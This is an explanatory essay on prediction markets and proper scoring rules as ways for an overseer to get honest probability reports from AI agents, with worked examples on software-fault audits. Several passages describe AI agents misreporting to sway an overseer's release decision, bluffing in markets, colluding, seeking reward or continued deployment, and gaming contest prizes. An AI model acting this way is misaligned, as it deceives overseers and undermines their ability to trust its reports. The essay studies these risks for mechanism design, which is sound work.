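# Markets and Scored Reports as Ways to Get Honest Answers from AI Agents

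## What is being compared, and what counts as an honest report?

Prediction markets and prediction polls both combine several forecasters' judgments into one probability. In a prediction market, forecasters trade claims that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price of a claim serves as the estimate. In a prediction poll, each forecaster submits a probability, an organiser combines them, and each forecaster is scored once the outcome is known. Both methods were developed with human forecasters, including weather forecasters and election traders, and researchers have since applied them to language models. For instance, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes markets in which three AI agents take turns trading a claim worth 1 if the answer to a question is Yes and 0 if it is No.

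An overseer, meaning a person or organisation that relies on AI agents for information, often cannot check the agents' reports when it needs the answer, and the agents may know more than it does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem of how to train an agent to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its questioner cannot observe. Markets and scored polls try to address this problem by setting rewards so that an agent does best by reporting what it believes.

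### One piece of software, three opinions

Suppose three AI agents have each inspected a piece of software before its release, and the overseer wants to know how likely the software is to contain a hidden fault. In a month, an audit will show whether it does. Assume for now that the auditors will find a fault if there is one. One agent believes the chance of a fault is 40%, another 50%, and the third 90%.

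In a poll, each agent submits a scored report, which is a probability that the overseer rewards by a fixed rule once the answer is known. Suppose three honest agents put the probability of a fault at 40%, 50% and 90%. The overseer sees all three numbers and can combine them however it prefers. The mean is 60%, the median is 50%, and a formula that gives more weight to agents with good records could produce a different number. After the audit, the overseer scores each agent on its own number and the result, so the 90% agent does best if there is a fault and the 40% agent does best if there is none. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) use "prediction poll" in this sense in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. An opinion survey differs because nobody scores its answers against an outcome.

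In a market, agents can trade a claim that pays one dollar if the auditors find a fault and nothing if they do not. The agent that gives a fault a 90% chance expects to profit by buying the claim at any price below 90 cents. The agent that gives it a 40% chance expects to profit by selling at any price above 40 cents, where selling means taking the money now and owing the dollar if the auditors find a fault. If they trade at 60 cents, the buyer expects to gain 30 cents and the seller expects to gain 20. But whatever one gains, the other loses. The buyer gains 40 cents if the auditors find a fault, and the seller gains 60 cents if they do not. This is an order-book market, or double auction, and stock exchanges work the same way. The main alternative is a market scoring rule, in which agents trade with an automated market maker that the overseer subsidises. Each agent earns money if it moves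 the price closer to the outcome and loses money if it moves the price further away.

At the end of a market, the overseer sees a price, plus a log of trades if it keeps one. The price depends on who traded last, how much money each agent had, and what each learned from watching the others. Suppose the three agents take one turn each with the market maker, and each moves the price to its own belief and ignores everyone else. The market then closes at 40%, 50% or 90%, depending only on who went last. Ideally, agents do learn from the price, so that the final one reflects all three inspections. In a poll, the overseer's formula combines the agents' reports instead. A poll also gets a number from every agent, whereas an agent that doesn't trade in a market may agree with the price, know nothing, or have no money left.

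Markets and scored reports measure forecasting skill differently. In the human forecasting tournament behind *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the organisers ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores, which penalise the squared gap between a report and the outcome.

### Honest, accurate, informative

A report is honest if it matches what the agent believes, and accurate if it matches the world. Suppose two agents each believe there is a 40% chance that a program is faulty. One reports 40%, and the other reports 90%, perhaps to look vigilant. If auditors then find a fault, the dishonest report scores better than the honest one. The overseer cannot tell from this one audit which agent was honest, or even whether 40% was a bad estimate, since events with a 40% chance happen often. Over many audits, the overseer can at least check calibration, meaning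 whether about 40 of every 100 programs that an agent gave a 40% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty.

Calibrated reports can still be uninformative. Suppose 30% of all the programs that reach the overseer have hidden faults, and an agent skips its inspections and reports 30% every time. Its reports are honest and, over many audits, calibrated, but they don't help the overseer decide which program to hold back. Informative reports separate the faulty programs from the sound ones. A second agent's report can also be uninformative. If the 40% agent and the 50% agent ran the same tests, the second report adds little to the first, even if both are honest. The overseer therefore wants rewards that give agents a reason both to inspect the programs and to report honestly.

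*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgment, match what is later observed, or benefit the people who act on it. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The idea that a belief lies behind a report needs more defence for AI models than for people. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. On a yes-or-no question about the software, the 40% agent would honestly answer "no fault", the 90% agent would honestly answer "fault", and the 50% agent could honestly give either answer. A request for a probability is more demanding because the agent must also report how strong its belief is. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses a working definition of belief based on consistency.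 The testers ask a model a question under a neutral prompt, ask again under a prompt that gives it a reason to deceive, and compare the two answers. They measure accuracy separately, by comparison with the facts.

That procedure is sensible but has an obvious gap. The neutral answer is itself a report, so a model that slanted its answers the same way everywhere would pass. Techniques for reading a model's internal workings can sometimes settle what it takes to be true. Where they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the concept of honesty as "operationally undefined". Markets and scored polls avoid part of this difficulty because the overseer doesn't need to read the agent's belief, only to set rewards so that the agent does best by reporting it. The overseer must still infer whether the agent did so.

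### When honesty is the best strategy

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. For a single scored report, this depends on the payment rule. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief, and the rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Some rules that sound fair are not proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability it put on the actual outcome would lead the 40% agent to report 0% and the 90% agent to report 100%. The condition is stricter for a market. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, require that an agent do best by moving the price to its own probability at once, without withholding information for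 later.

The standard theorems depend heavily on their assumptions, including some about what the agent wants. They assume that it wants only the payment and is risk-neutral, so that it values 50 cents for certain the same as an even chance of a dollar. An agent that dislikes risk may prefer a safer report to an honest one. An agent with an outside stake, meaning anything it wants from the result beyond the mechanism's reward, may accept a loss on its report to get it.

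Another assumption concerns how far ahead the agent looks. A myopic agent maximises the reward from its present report or trade and ignores later ones. A poll with one report per question gives an agent little to look ahead to, but in a market it can trade more than once. The 90% agent could begin by selling, push the price down to 30%, wait for the others to take the low price as evidence that the software is sound, and then buy at that price. Chen and Pennock call this bluffing, and it is why they describe market scoring rules as incentive compatible only in the myopic sense, for an agent that trades once.

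The usual theorems also assume that each agent chooses its report alone. A "best strategy" can then mean one that is best whatever the others do, or one that is best if the others are honest. Chen and Pennock write that only the second, weaker sense is available for the known mechanisms in which agents interact. Neither sense covers a group that chooses its reports together.

The discussion so far concerns which reports a rule rewards, which is a separate question from what participants actually do. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews how experimenters test what people do. Some tests look at behaviour inside the mechanism, and others look directly at how people respond to its incentives. A rule that is sound in theory can still confuse people, and there is no guarantee that a language model will respond to it any better.

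### What an AI agent is paid in

Money can serve as the incentive for human traders. For an AI agent, the most common counterpart is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model act, score the result, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the software case, they would use the agents' scores in the next round of training. A model trained this way need not want the score or even have a concept of it. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) argues that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. However, since 2022 Turner has come to think it more likely that models pursue reward directly, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

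Reward can also mean selection for further use, where the overseer keeps the agents with good records and retires the rest. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes an AI that seeks a high score from one that seeks to stay in deployment. The second would accept a lower score if it expected its report to persuade the overseer to keep it.

The reward may also be a budget that the agent can spend. Market earnings work like this, because a trader with more money can move the next price further. Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* describes the ideal case, in which better forecasters gain both earnings and influence at the expense of the others. A poll that weights agents by their past scores similarly gives those with better scores more influence. In both cases, agents have a reason to want reward now so that they can influence later questions, which is a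 problem for any theorem that assumes agents are myopic.

How far ahead a trained agent looks is partly the developers' choice. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action at step *t* in proportion to its return,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. With γ at 0, each trade gets credit for its own profit only, and training favours myopic trading. With γ near 1, or with a single reward at the end for total profit, an early bluff gets credit for the cheap purchases it made possible. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and those actions need not all belong to one conversation. If developers reward the three inspectors for the accuracy of their average, the three are on one team before any of them thinks of colluding.

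A theorem that honesty maximises expected reward predicts a model's behaviour only to the extent that the model responds to that reward, either by working out what will score well or through habits instilled by training. A model that hardly responds to reward could be honest or dishonest whichever of the two the scoring rule favours. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure the more deliberate kind of response, in which the model works out what will score well. They train two copies of a model on invented documents that attribute opposite preferences to the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, and measure how much the copies' behaviour differs. They treat reward-seeking as varying in degree and by setting, so a model might reason about its grader on a coding task but not in ordinary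 chat.

High scores do not reveal an agent's motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that very different motives can all earn the maximum score in training. An agent might report a 40% probability because it wants the score, because it has a patchwork of habits that happen to score well, or because a good record keeps it in use and so serves some longer plan. Its reports would be the same in all three cases until circumstances changed.

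Friedl and colleagues give an example similar to the software one. Developers train an agent to label code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The agent may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it may just as well learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn the same reward throughout training, but they give different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper's impossibility theorem generalises this. If the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training set, then training that depends only on behaviour, and does not favour any of the equally capable agents, is not guaranteed to produce the honest one.

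### Where the assumptions give way

The most obvious threat to honest reporting is a stake in the overseer's decision that comes from outside the mechanism. Suppose the 90% agent wrote the software, has learned to want its code released, and knows that the overseer will release anything with a combined estimate below 50%. If it reports 0%, the mean of the three reports drops from 60% to 30% and the overseer releases the software. Manipulation is a report or trade meant to move the overseer's estimate away from what the agent believes. A stake can also come from the mechanism itself. Chen and Pennock imagine a developer who trades on when a piece of software will be delivered and then works to make the bet succeed.

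The lie moved the estimate by 30 points because there were only three reports. Among thirty agents with the same mean of 60%, it would have moved the estimate by 3 points. A thin market, which has few traders or little money in it, has a similar problem. One participant can move the price, and an honest trader may find nobody to trade with.

Some answers can't be checked. An audit may cost too much or come too late, and some questions have no audit at all, such as Chen and Pennock's examples of the quality of a film and the extinction of the human race. A weak audit can also distort reports. Suppose the auditors catch only half of all faults and raise no false alarms. An agent that is 90% confident there is a fault should then expect them to report one with a probability of 45%. A rule that pays according to the auditors' finding rewards the agent for submitting 45%, which is its honest estimate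 that the auditors will report a fault, although the overseer wanted its estimate that a fault exists. Peer prediction does not use an audit, and instead scores each report by how well it helps predict the other agents' reports.

Whether agents coordinate matters more when they are scored against one another. Collusion is coordinated reporting or trading by several agents, whether they agree on it openly or arrive at it without communicating. It can be a problem even when every report is audited, and Neyman notes that paying each expert separately by a proper scoring rule encourages it. Three copies of one model might collude without communicating, since each can guess what the others will do. Similar models also tend to be wrong on the same questions without intending to coordinate, which is known as correlated errors. An overseer who sees three matching reports therefore cannot tell from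 the match alone whether they are three separate confirmations, a shared mistake, or collusion.

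## When does a scored report reward the truth?

Suppose the overseer employs a single inspector, which tries only to maximize its expected score and believes there is a 70% chance that the software has a hidden fault. Let *b* be the probability it believes and *p* the probability it reports. Under a strictly proper rule, reporting *p* = *b* has a higher expected score than any other report. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected score than *p* = *b*, but others may tie with it. A rule that gives every report the same score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

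### Two strictly proper rules

The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. In the version that Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) use in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, the agent receives

1 − 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens, and 1 − 2*p*² if it does not.

An agent with belief *b* therefore expects

*b*[1 − 2(1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *b*)[1 − 2*p*²] = 1 − 2(*p*² − 2*bp* + *b*) = 1 − 2*b*(1 − *b*) − 2(*p* − *b*)².

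The agent chooses only *p*, and *p* appears only in the last term. That term is zero when *p* = *b* and negative for every other report, so the agent's best report is always its true belief. If the inspector that believes a fault is 70% likely reports 70%, it receives 0.82 if there is a fault and 0.02 if there is none. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If it reports 90% instead, it receives 0.98 or −0.62, and its expected score falls to 0.50.

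The logarithmic rule pays ln(*p*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The expected payment, *b* ln(*p*) + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *p*), has its only maximum at *p* = *b*, so this rule is strictly proper too. It differs from the quadratic rule mainly near 0% and 100%. If an agent believes there is a 1% chance of a fault but reports 0.01%, the lie lowers its expected payment by 0.0002 under the quadratic rule and by 0.036 under the logarithmic rule, about 180 times as much. If it believes 70% and reports 90%, the logarithmic penalty is only about twice the quadratic one. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it would for a rare but disastrous fault. However, the rule's penalties have no limit. An agent that reports 0% for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and an overseer cannot collect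 an infinite penalty.

### What a lie costs

The last term of the quadratic formula, 2(*p* − *b*)², is the expected loss from a lie. The 70% inspector loses 0.08 by reporting 90%, 0.02 by reporting 80%, 0.005 by reporting 75% and 0.0002 by reporting 71%. Halving a lie cuts the loss to a quarter, so an agent with even a slight reason to shade its number loses almost nothing by shading it a little.

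The overseer can discourage lying by multiplying every payment by *k*, which keeps the rule strictly proper and multiplies the expected loss from each lie by *k*. If an agent can gain something worth *v* by reporting a number that differs from its belief by *d*, it gains by lying whenever 2*kd*² is less than *v*, or equivalently when *d* is less than √(*v*/(2*k*)). To halve that limit, the overseer must make the payments four times as large. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, make a similar comparison for reports that trigger an approval, and find the report at which the expected loss from misreporting equals the value of the approval.

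Higher stakes also give an agent more reason to investigate before it reports. Suppose that 30% of programs have faults, and that an inspection would move the agent's belief to either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. An agent that skips the inspection and honestly reports 30% expects a score of 0.58. One that inspects expects 0.82 if its belief moves to 10% and 0.50 if it moves to 50%, or 0.66 on average. The inspection is worth 0.08*k* to the agent, so if it costs more than that, the agent does better to skip it.

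The scoring rule that best motivates an agent to do research is not necessarily the one that best rewards precise reports. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) cap the payments and ask which proper rule makes an agent willing to bear the highest research cost. For two outcomes, they find an optimal rule whose payments depend only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the base rate. If the base rate is 30%, an agent that believes the probability is 90% gains nothing by reporting 90% rather than 50%.

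### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many forecasting competitions compute proper scores but reward only the top scorer. The proof then no longer applies, because an agent trying to get the highest score in the group isn't trying to maximize its expected score. In the earlier example, three inspectors believe the chance of a fault is 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three report honestly, the 90% inspector wins when there is a fault, the 40% inspector wins when there is none, and the 50% inspector never wins. If the 50% inspector reported 95% instead, it would beat the other two whenever there is a fault, which it believes will happen half the time.

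In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, which makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. An overseer can correct for this only if it knows how much each agent cares about winning.

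Real contestants do reason this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball run by the data-science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. An overseer that keeps the top-scoring AI model and retires the others sets up the same contest.

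In the contest modeled in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), forecasters exaggerate completely when they greatly outnumber the events. Each picks an outcome and reports a 100% probability for it. If thirty agents all believed that a fault was 70% likely, about 21 would report 100% and 9 would report 0%. The overseer could recover the 70% from the full set of reports, but any single report would be nearly useless.

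A common reply is that honest forecasting works best once there are many questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives this some support. It simulates a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others for a place in the top three. In a five-question tournament, the forecaster earned a place 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. Beyond about ten questions, distorting any one forecast helped much less.

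The reply fails, though, when one contestant is far ahead. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study an informed forecaster whose rivals know nothing and report about 50% on every question. If the true probabilities are all 10% or 90%, and there are at least 32 questions, the informed forecaster is more likely to win if it reports 30% and 70% instead. This lowers its expected score but makes the score vary less. Two well-matched rivals who are unsure of each other's reports will be roughly honest, but Monroe and colleagues conjecture that good forecasters in a larger group will exaggerate again, since each must beat the best of the others.

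### Randomised prizes

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can be strictly incentive compatible. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while an agent has infinitely many possible reports, so some lies must do as well as the truth. Their repair is to hold a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With *n* agents, agent *i* wins with probability

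1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*R*ᵢ − average *R* of the others),

where *R* is a quadratic score scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These probabilities always add up to 1. Agent *i* can affect only its own score, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising *R*ᵢ, and honesty is again its best report. If there is a fault, the inspectors who reported 40%, 50% and 90% win with probabilities of about 26%, 31% and 43%. If there is none, the probabilities are 46%, 41% and 13%.

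The lottery encourages honesty, but with *n* agents, none can have more than a 2/*n* chance of winning. Among thirty agents, even a perfect forecaster facing very poor rivals would win at most one time in fifteen. The incentive to be honest is also weak. With thirty agents, misreporting a probability by 20 percentage points lowers an agent's chance of winning by only about 0.13 percentage points. A second version runs one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But this version keeps agents honest only if information about one question doesn't help them predict the others, which would not hold for programs that share code. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the honesty requirement, asking only that any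 report more than a small distance from the agent's belief be a losing strategy.

### Agents that dislike risk

Risk aversion pushes reports towards 50%. In Liu and Saona's example, an agent believes a project has a 75% chance of success, and a quadratic rule pays it up to 100. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, so an agent that dislikes risk enough will report 50% instead of 75%.

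Raising the stakes makes this distortion worse. Liu and Saona model an agent that values a payment *z* at −e^(−θ*z*), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. For such an agent, under the quadratic rule with payments multiplied by *k*, the best report satisfies

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + θ*k*(4*p* − 2) = ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)).

An agent whose belief is 70% does best to report 68.4% when θ*k* is 0.1, 60.5% when it is 1, and 51.9% when it is 10. An overseer that raises *k* to deter other lies therefore gets reports closer to 50% from a cautious agent.

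If the overseer knows the agent's attitude to risk, it can adjust the payments to cancel the effect of that attitude. If it doesn't, it can pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. In the example above, the honest agent would receive a 93.75% or a 43.75% chance of the prize, depending on the outcome, which gives it an overall chance of 81.25%. A report of 50% would give it a 75% chance. Any agent that wants the prize prefers the higher chance, however much it dislikes risk. The contest lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues share this advantage.

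### Scores that weigh outcomes unevenly

Some scoring systems begin with a proper rule and then, often by accident, make it count for more under one outcome than under the other. If the quadratic score counts *w*₁ times when the event happens and *w*₀ times when it does not, the best report is

*w*₁*b* / (*w*₁*b* + *w*₀(1 − *b*)),

which, for any belief short of certainty, equals *b* only if the weights are equal.

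Sempere and Lawsen found an extreme case on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform. The platform multiplied each forecaster's Brier score by the share of the time the question was open during which the forecaster had a forecast in place. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks covers all of the time the question is open if the answer is Yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is No. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% then gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

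Impatience has a similar effect. If an event could happen at any time before a deadline and the organiser scores forecasts as soon as it happens, forecasters wait until the deadline for their score only if the event doesn't happen. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that a forecaster that values later rewards less then has an incentive to overstate the chance of the event. They tested for this on Metaculus, a platform that awards reputation points, by comparing 775 events with fixed dates and 798 that could happen early. Among forecasts of 25%, 23.2% of the fixed-date events occurred, compared with 17.1% of those that could happen early. The gap remained after they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster with itself.

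Nobody can observe what these forecasters believed, so the evidence for deliberate shading is indirect. Forecasters who are merely slow to lower their forecasts as a deadline approaches would produce the same pattern. Developers could give an AI agent the same incentive to shade by discounting later rewards in training. Settling every score on one fixed date would remove the incentive but would mean a longer wait for scores.

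### Scores that depend on the crowd

Subtracting other forecasters' scores from an agent's score keeps honesty its best strategy, but multiplying its score by another agent's report can make a false report better. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) score each forecaster by its own score minus the average score of the others. The forecaster cannot change what the others score, so its best report is still its belief. Witkowski and colleagues consider an agent whose quadratic score the organiser multiplies by another agent's report. If the other agent always knows the answer, the multiplier is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. The first agent's score then counts only if the event happens, so it should report 100% whatever it believes.

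Even a subtractive score can distort what agents do before they report. Sempere and Lawsen show that if agents are ranked by a running total of their scores relative to the crowd, an agent that knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average, which never does worse than staying out. If they are ranked by an average of those scores, an agent should skip questions on which the crowd is already nearly right, because they would lower its average. In both cases, helping a rival hurts an agent's own score. Of the ten top-ranked Metaculus forecasters they checked, nine commented on no more than 21% of the questions they forecast, and one top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less for this reason. The overseer of AI agents can stop the skipping by assigning the questions, but getting agents to share their evidence is harder while their scores depend on beating one another.

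### Why keep the reports separate?

An agent giving a scored report needs no money of its own and no counterparty willing to lose to it. The overseer can question a single agent about a fault that nobody else has looked for. In a simple betting market, by contrast, no price forms unless several people bet on the same event, as Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

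Separate reports from several agents preserve information that an average loses. Reports of 40%, 50% and 90% have the same mean as three reports of 60%, but only the first set would give the overseer a reason to ask the 90% agent what it found. Neyman and Roughgarden's reasons for wanting each expert's own belief include being able to see disagreement, weight experts by trustworthiness and track each one's accuracy.

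Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which averaging exaggerated forecasts works better than averaging truthful ones, because a simple average is too cautious and the exaggeration offsets this. They add that formulas that push the average towards the extremes consistently outperform simple averages in practice and can use truthful reports.

Track records take a long time to build because a small lie or error lowers an agent's average score only slightly. Suppose the true chance of a fault is 70% on every program, and one agent always reports 70% while another always reports 60%. The first agent gains only 0.02 per question on average, and it scores worse whenever there is no fault. It takes about 230 independent questions before the first agent has a 95% chance of being ahead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) argues against winner-takes-all prizes on similar grounds, since the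 winner of a short tournament may just have been lucky.

Keeping the reports separate also depends on timing. A proper rule rewards an agent for reporting what it believes at the time, and an agent that has seen the others' numbers will sensibly believe something closer to them. Its report is honest, but an overseer that averages it with the rest counts the same evidence twice. To get three inspections' worth of information, the overseer must collect all the reports before revealing any, and must pay for all three even if they are identical. Hanson's market scoring rule avoids the repeated payment by paying each agent only for how much it improves on the previous report.

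## When does a market reward the truth?

In an order-book market the traders pay one another, so the overseer doesn't have to pay for reports, including duplicates. But one trader's profit is always another's loss, so a rational trader should wonder why anyone would take the losing side.

### The no-trade problem

Alice and Bob are traders, who could be people or AI agents. A program has a 50% chance of a hidden fault, and each of them has run a separate test on it that gives the right answer 80% of the time. They both know this, but neither knows the other's result. Alice's test found a fault, so she believes there is an 80% chance of one. Bob's test found nothing, so he believes the chance is 20%. It seems that Alice could pay Bob 60 cents for the claim that pays one dollar if there is a fault, with both expecting to gain.

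If she offers to, Bob can infer that her test found a fault. His own test found nothing, and two equally reliable tests with opposite results cancel out, so he now believes the chance is 50% and will sell only above 50 cents. Alice can make a similar inference. If Bob's test had also found a fault, he would now believe the chance was 94% and would refuse 60 cents. So if he accepts, his test must have found nothing, and the claim is worth only 50 cents to her as well. Alice expects to lose at any price above 50 cents, Bob expects to lose at any price below it, and neither expects to gain at exactly 50 cents. In the earlier example, the 90% and 40% inspectors traded at 60 cents only because each ignored what the other's willingness to trade implied.

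Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved the general result, now called the no-trade theorem. Their traders dislike risk and have already made every trade that would benefit them all given their shared prior beliefs. Each then receives private information. They still will not trade if a trade requires common knowledge that everyone accepts it (each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on). Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, apply this to prediction markets. Rational, risk-neutral traders with a common prior will not trade in an unsubsidised market, however different their information.

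People trade a lot in real markets, so some of these conditions must fail there. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) suggests that many traders are irrational or bet to show off their expertise. Others trade to hedge a risk. Economists use the term "noise traders" for people who trade for reasons unrelated to information, and informed traders can profit at their expense. An overseer with three AI inspectors has no crowd of noise traders to rely on. Chen and colleagues note that even with such a crowd, a trader who alone holds some information does best to let it reach the price gradually.

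Order books also need at least two willing traders, so an agent that alone knows about a fault cannot reveal it there.

### Paying for improvements

Hanson's market scoring rule gets around both problems by having the overseer put in some money. The overseer chooses a proper scoring rule *s* and posts an initial report. Any trader can then replace the current report with a new one, on condition that it receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the old one. For changing the report from *r*ₜ₋₁ to *r*ₜ, it therefore gets

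*s*(*r*ₜ) − *s*(*r*ₜ₋₁)

once the outcome is known. The trader cannot change the second term, so a trader that reports once faces the same choice as an agent giving a single scored report.

The logarithmic version, or LMSR, uses the logarithmic rule with every payment multiplied by *b*, which no longer stands for a belief. Suppose *b* is 100, the initial report is 50%, and three inspectors report 40%, then 50%, then 90%. If there is a fault, they receive −22.3, 22.3 and 58.8. If there is none, they receive 18.2, −18.2 and −160.9. Each inspector receives the score for its own report minus the score for the report before it, so the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added. The overseer therefore pays a total of 58.8 if there is a fault and −160.9 if there is none, the same as for a single report of 90%.

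A trader that repeats the current report earns nothing. Hanson points out that traders as a group can earn only what some single report would have earned. This also limits how much a coalition could extract from the overseer.

The same rule can run as a market. An automated market maker sells claims that pay 1 if there is a fault and claims that pay 1 if there is none. If it has sold *q*₁ of the first and *q*₂ of the second, the LMSR cost function is

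*C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)),

and a trader who changes the totals pays the difference in *C*. The current price of a claim on a fault is

e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*)).

The two prices always add up to 1, and buying a claim raises its price. With a larger *b*, it takes more claims to move the price by the same amount.

If the market opens at 50%, the overseer can lose at most *b* ln 2, or 69.3 when *b* is 100, which happens if traders push the price all the way to the correct outcome. With *n* outcomes that open at equal prices, the maximum loss is *b* ln *n*. At other opening prices, the maximum depends on the outcome. If the market opens at a 30% chance of a fault, the overseer can lose up to 120.4 if there is a fault and 35.7 if there is none. If the overseer also believes the chance is 30%, its expected maximum loss is 61.1. Hanson shows that the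 overseer minimises its expected loss by opening the market at its own belief.

### A single trade

Suppose *b* is 100, a claim on a fault costs 50 cents, and a trader believes a fault is 80% likely. To move the price to 80 cents, the trader must buy about 138.6 claims for $91.60, an average of 66 cents each. If there is a fault, the claims pay $138.60 and the trader makes $47.00. If there is no fault, it loses the $91.60 it spent. Its expected profit is 0.8 × $47.00 − 0.2 × $91.60, or about $19.

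If the trader stopped at 70 cents, it would expect to make 16.7, and if it went on to 90 cents, 14.8. Each claim costs slightly more than the one before, and the trader gains by buying until the next one costs what it believes a claim is worth. A myopic trader therefore moves the price exactly to its own belief. In general, a trader with belief *p* that moves the price from *r* to *p* expects to earn

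*b*[*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when *p* = *r* and positive otherwise, so anyone who disagrees with the price expects to profit from correcting it. They don't need a counterparty who is willing to lose.

The trader needs enough money to cover its possible loss. With only 50 to spend, the same trader could push the price no further than about 70 cents, so the price would show the overseer the trader's budget rather than its belief. A smaller *b* lets a trader move the price further with the same money, which matters when there are few traders, but it also makes the price cheaper to manipulate.

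### When Alice gets to trade again

Suppose Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Neither has a reason to mislead anyone on their last trade, so both make that trade honestly. If Alice can infer Bob's information from his trade, the closing price reflects everything the two of them know, whatever she did at the start. Their combined expected profit is therefore fixed, and Alice does best by making a first trade that leaves Bob as little expected profit as possible.

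That trade depends on how their information fits together. In the earlier example of two tests that are each 80% reliable, with *b* still at 100 and the price starting at 50%, the two traders expect to make 31.9 between them. Whoever honestly trades first expects 19.3 of it, and the other expects 12.6, because a second test of the same thing adds less than the first. Alice should trade honestly straight away, because waiting would give Bob the larger share and bluffing would be even worse. If her test found a fault and she moved the price to 20%, and Bob believed her, she would expect to lose 7.9 overall, even after buying back at the end.

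Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each inspect a different part of a two-part program. Each part has an independent 50% chance of a defect, and the program fails only if both are defective, so the price of a claim on failure opens at 25%. Chen and colleagues use an equivalent example, in which each trader sees one coin toss and the claim pays if both coins land heads. The traders again share a fixed sum of about 56, but this time whoever honestly trades first expects only 21.6 and the other expects 34.7. Finding one defect raises the probability of failure only to 50%, while finding the second raises it from 50% to 100%. Alice does better to wait until Bob reveals what he found and then trade on both findings.

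Here too, Alice can profit more by bluffing than by trading honestly. If Bob always believed her, he would move the price to 100% whenever she signalled a defect and he had found one himself. If her part was sound, she could then sell at an enormous profit. Chen and colleagues consider the case where Alice can only trade honestly or act as though her part is defective. With these probabilities, she trades honestly two-thirds of the time and otherwise signals a defect whatever she found. Bob therefore moves the price only to 75% when she signals a defect and his own part is defective.

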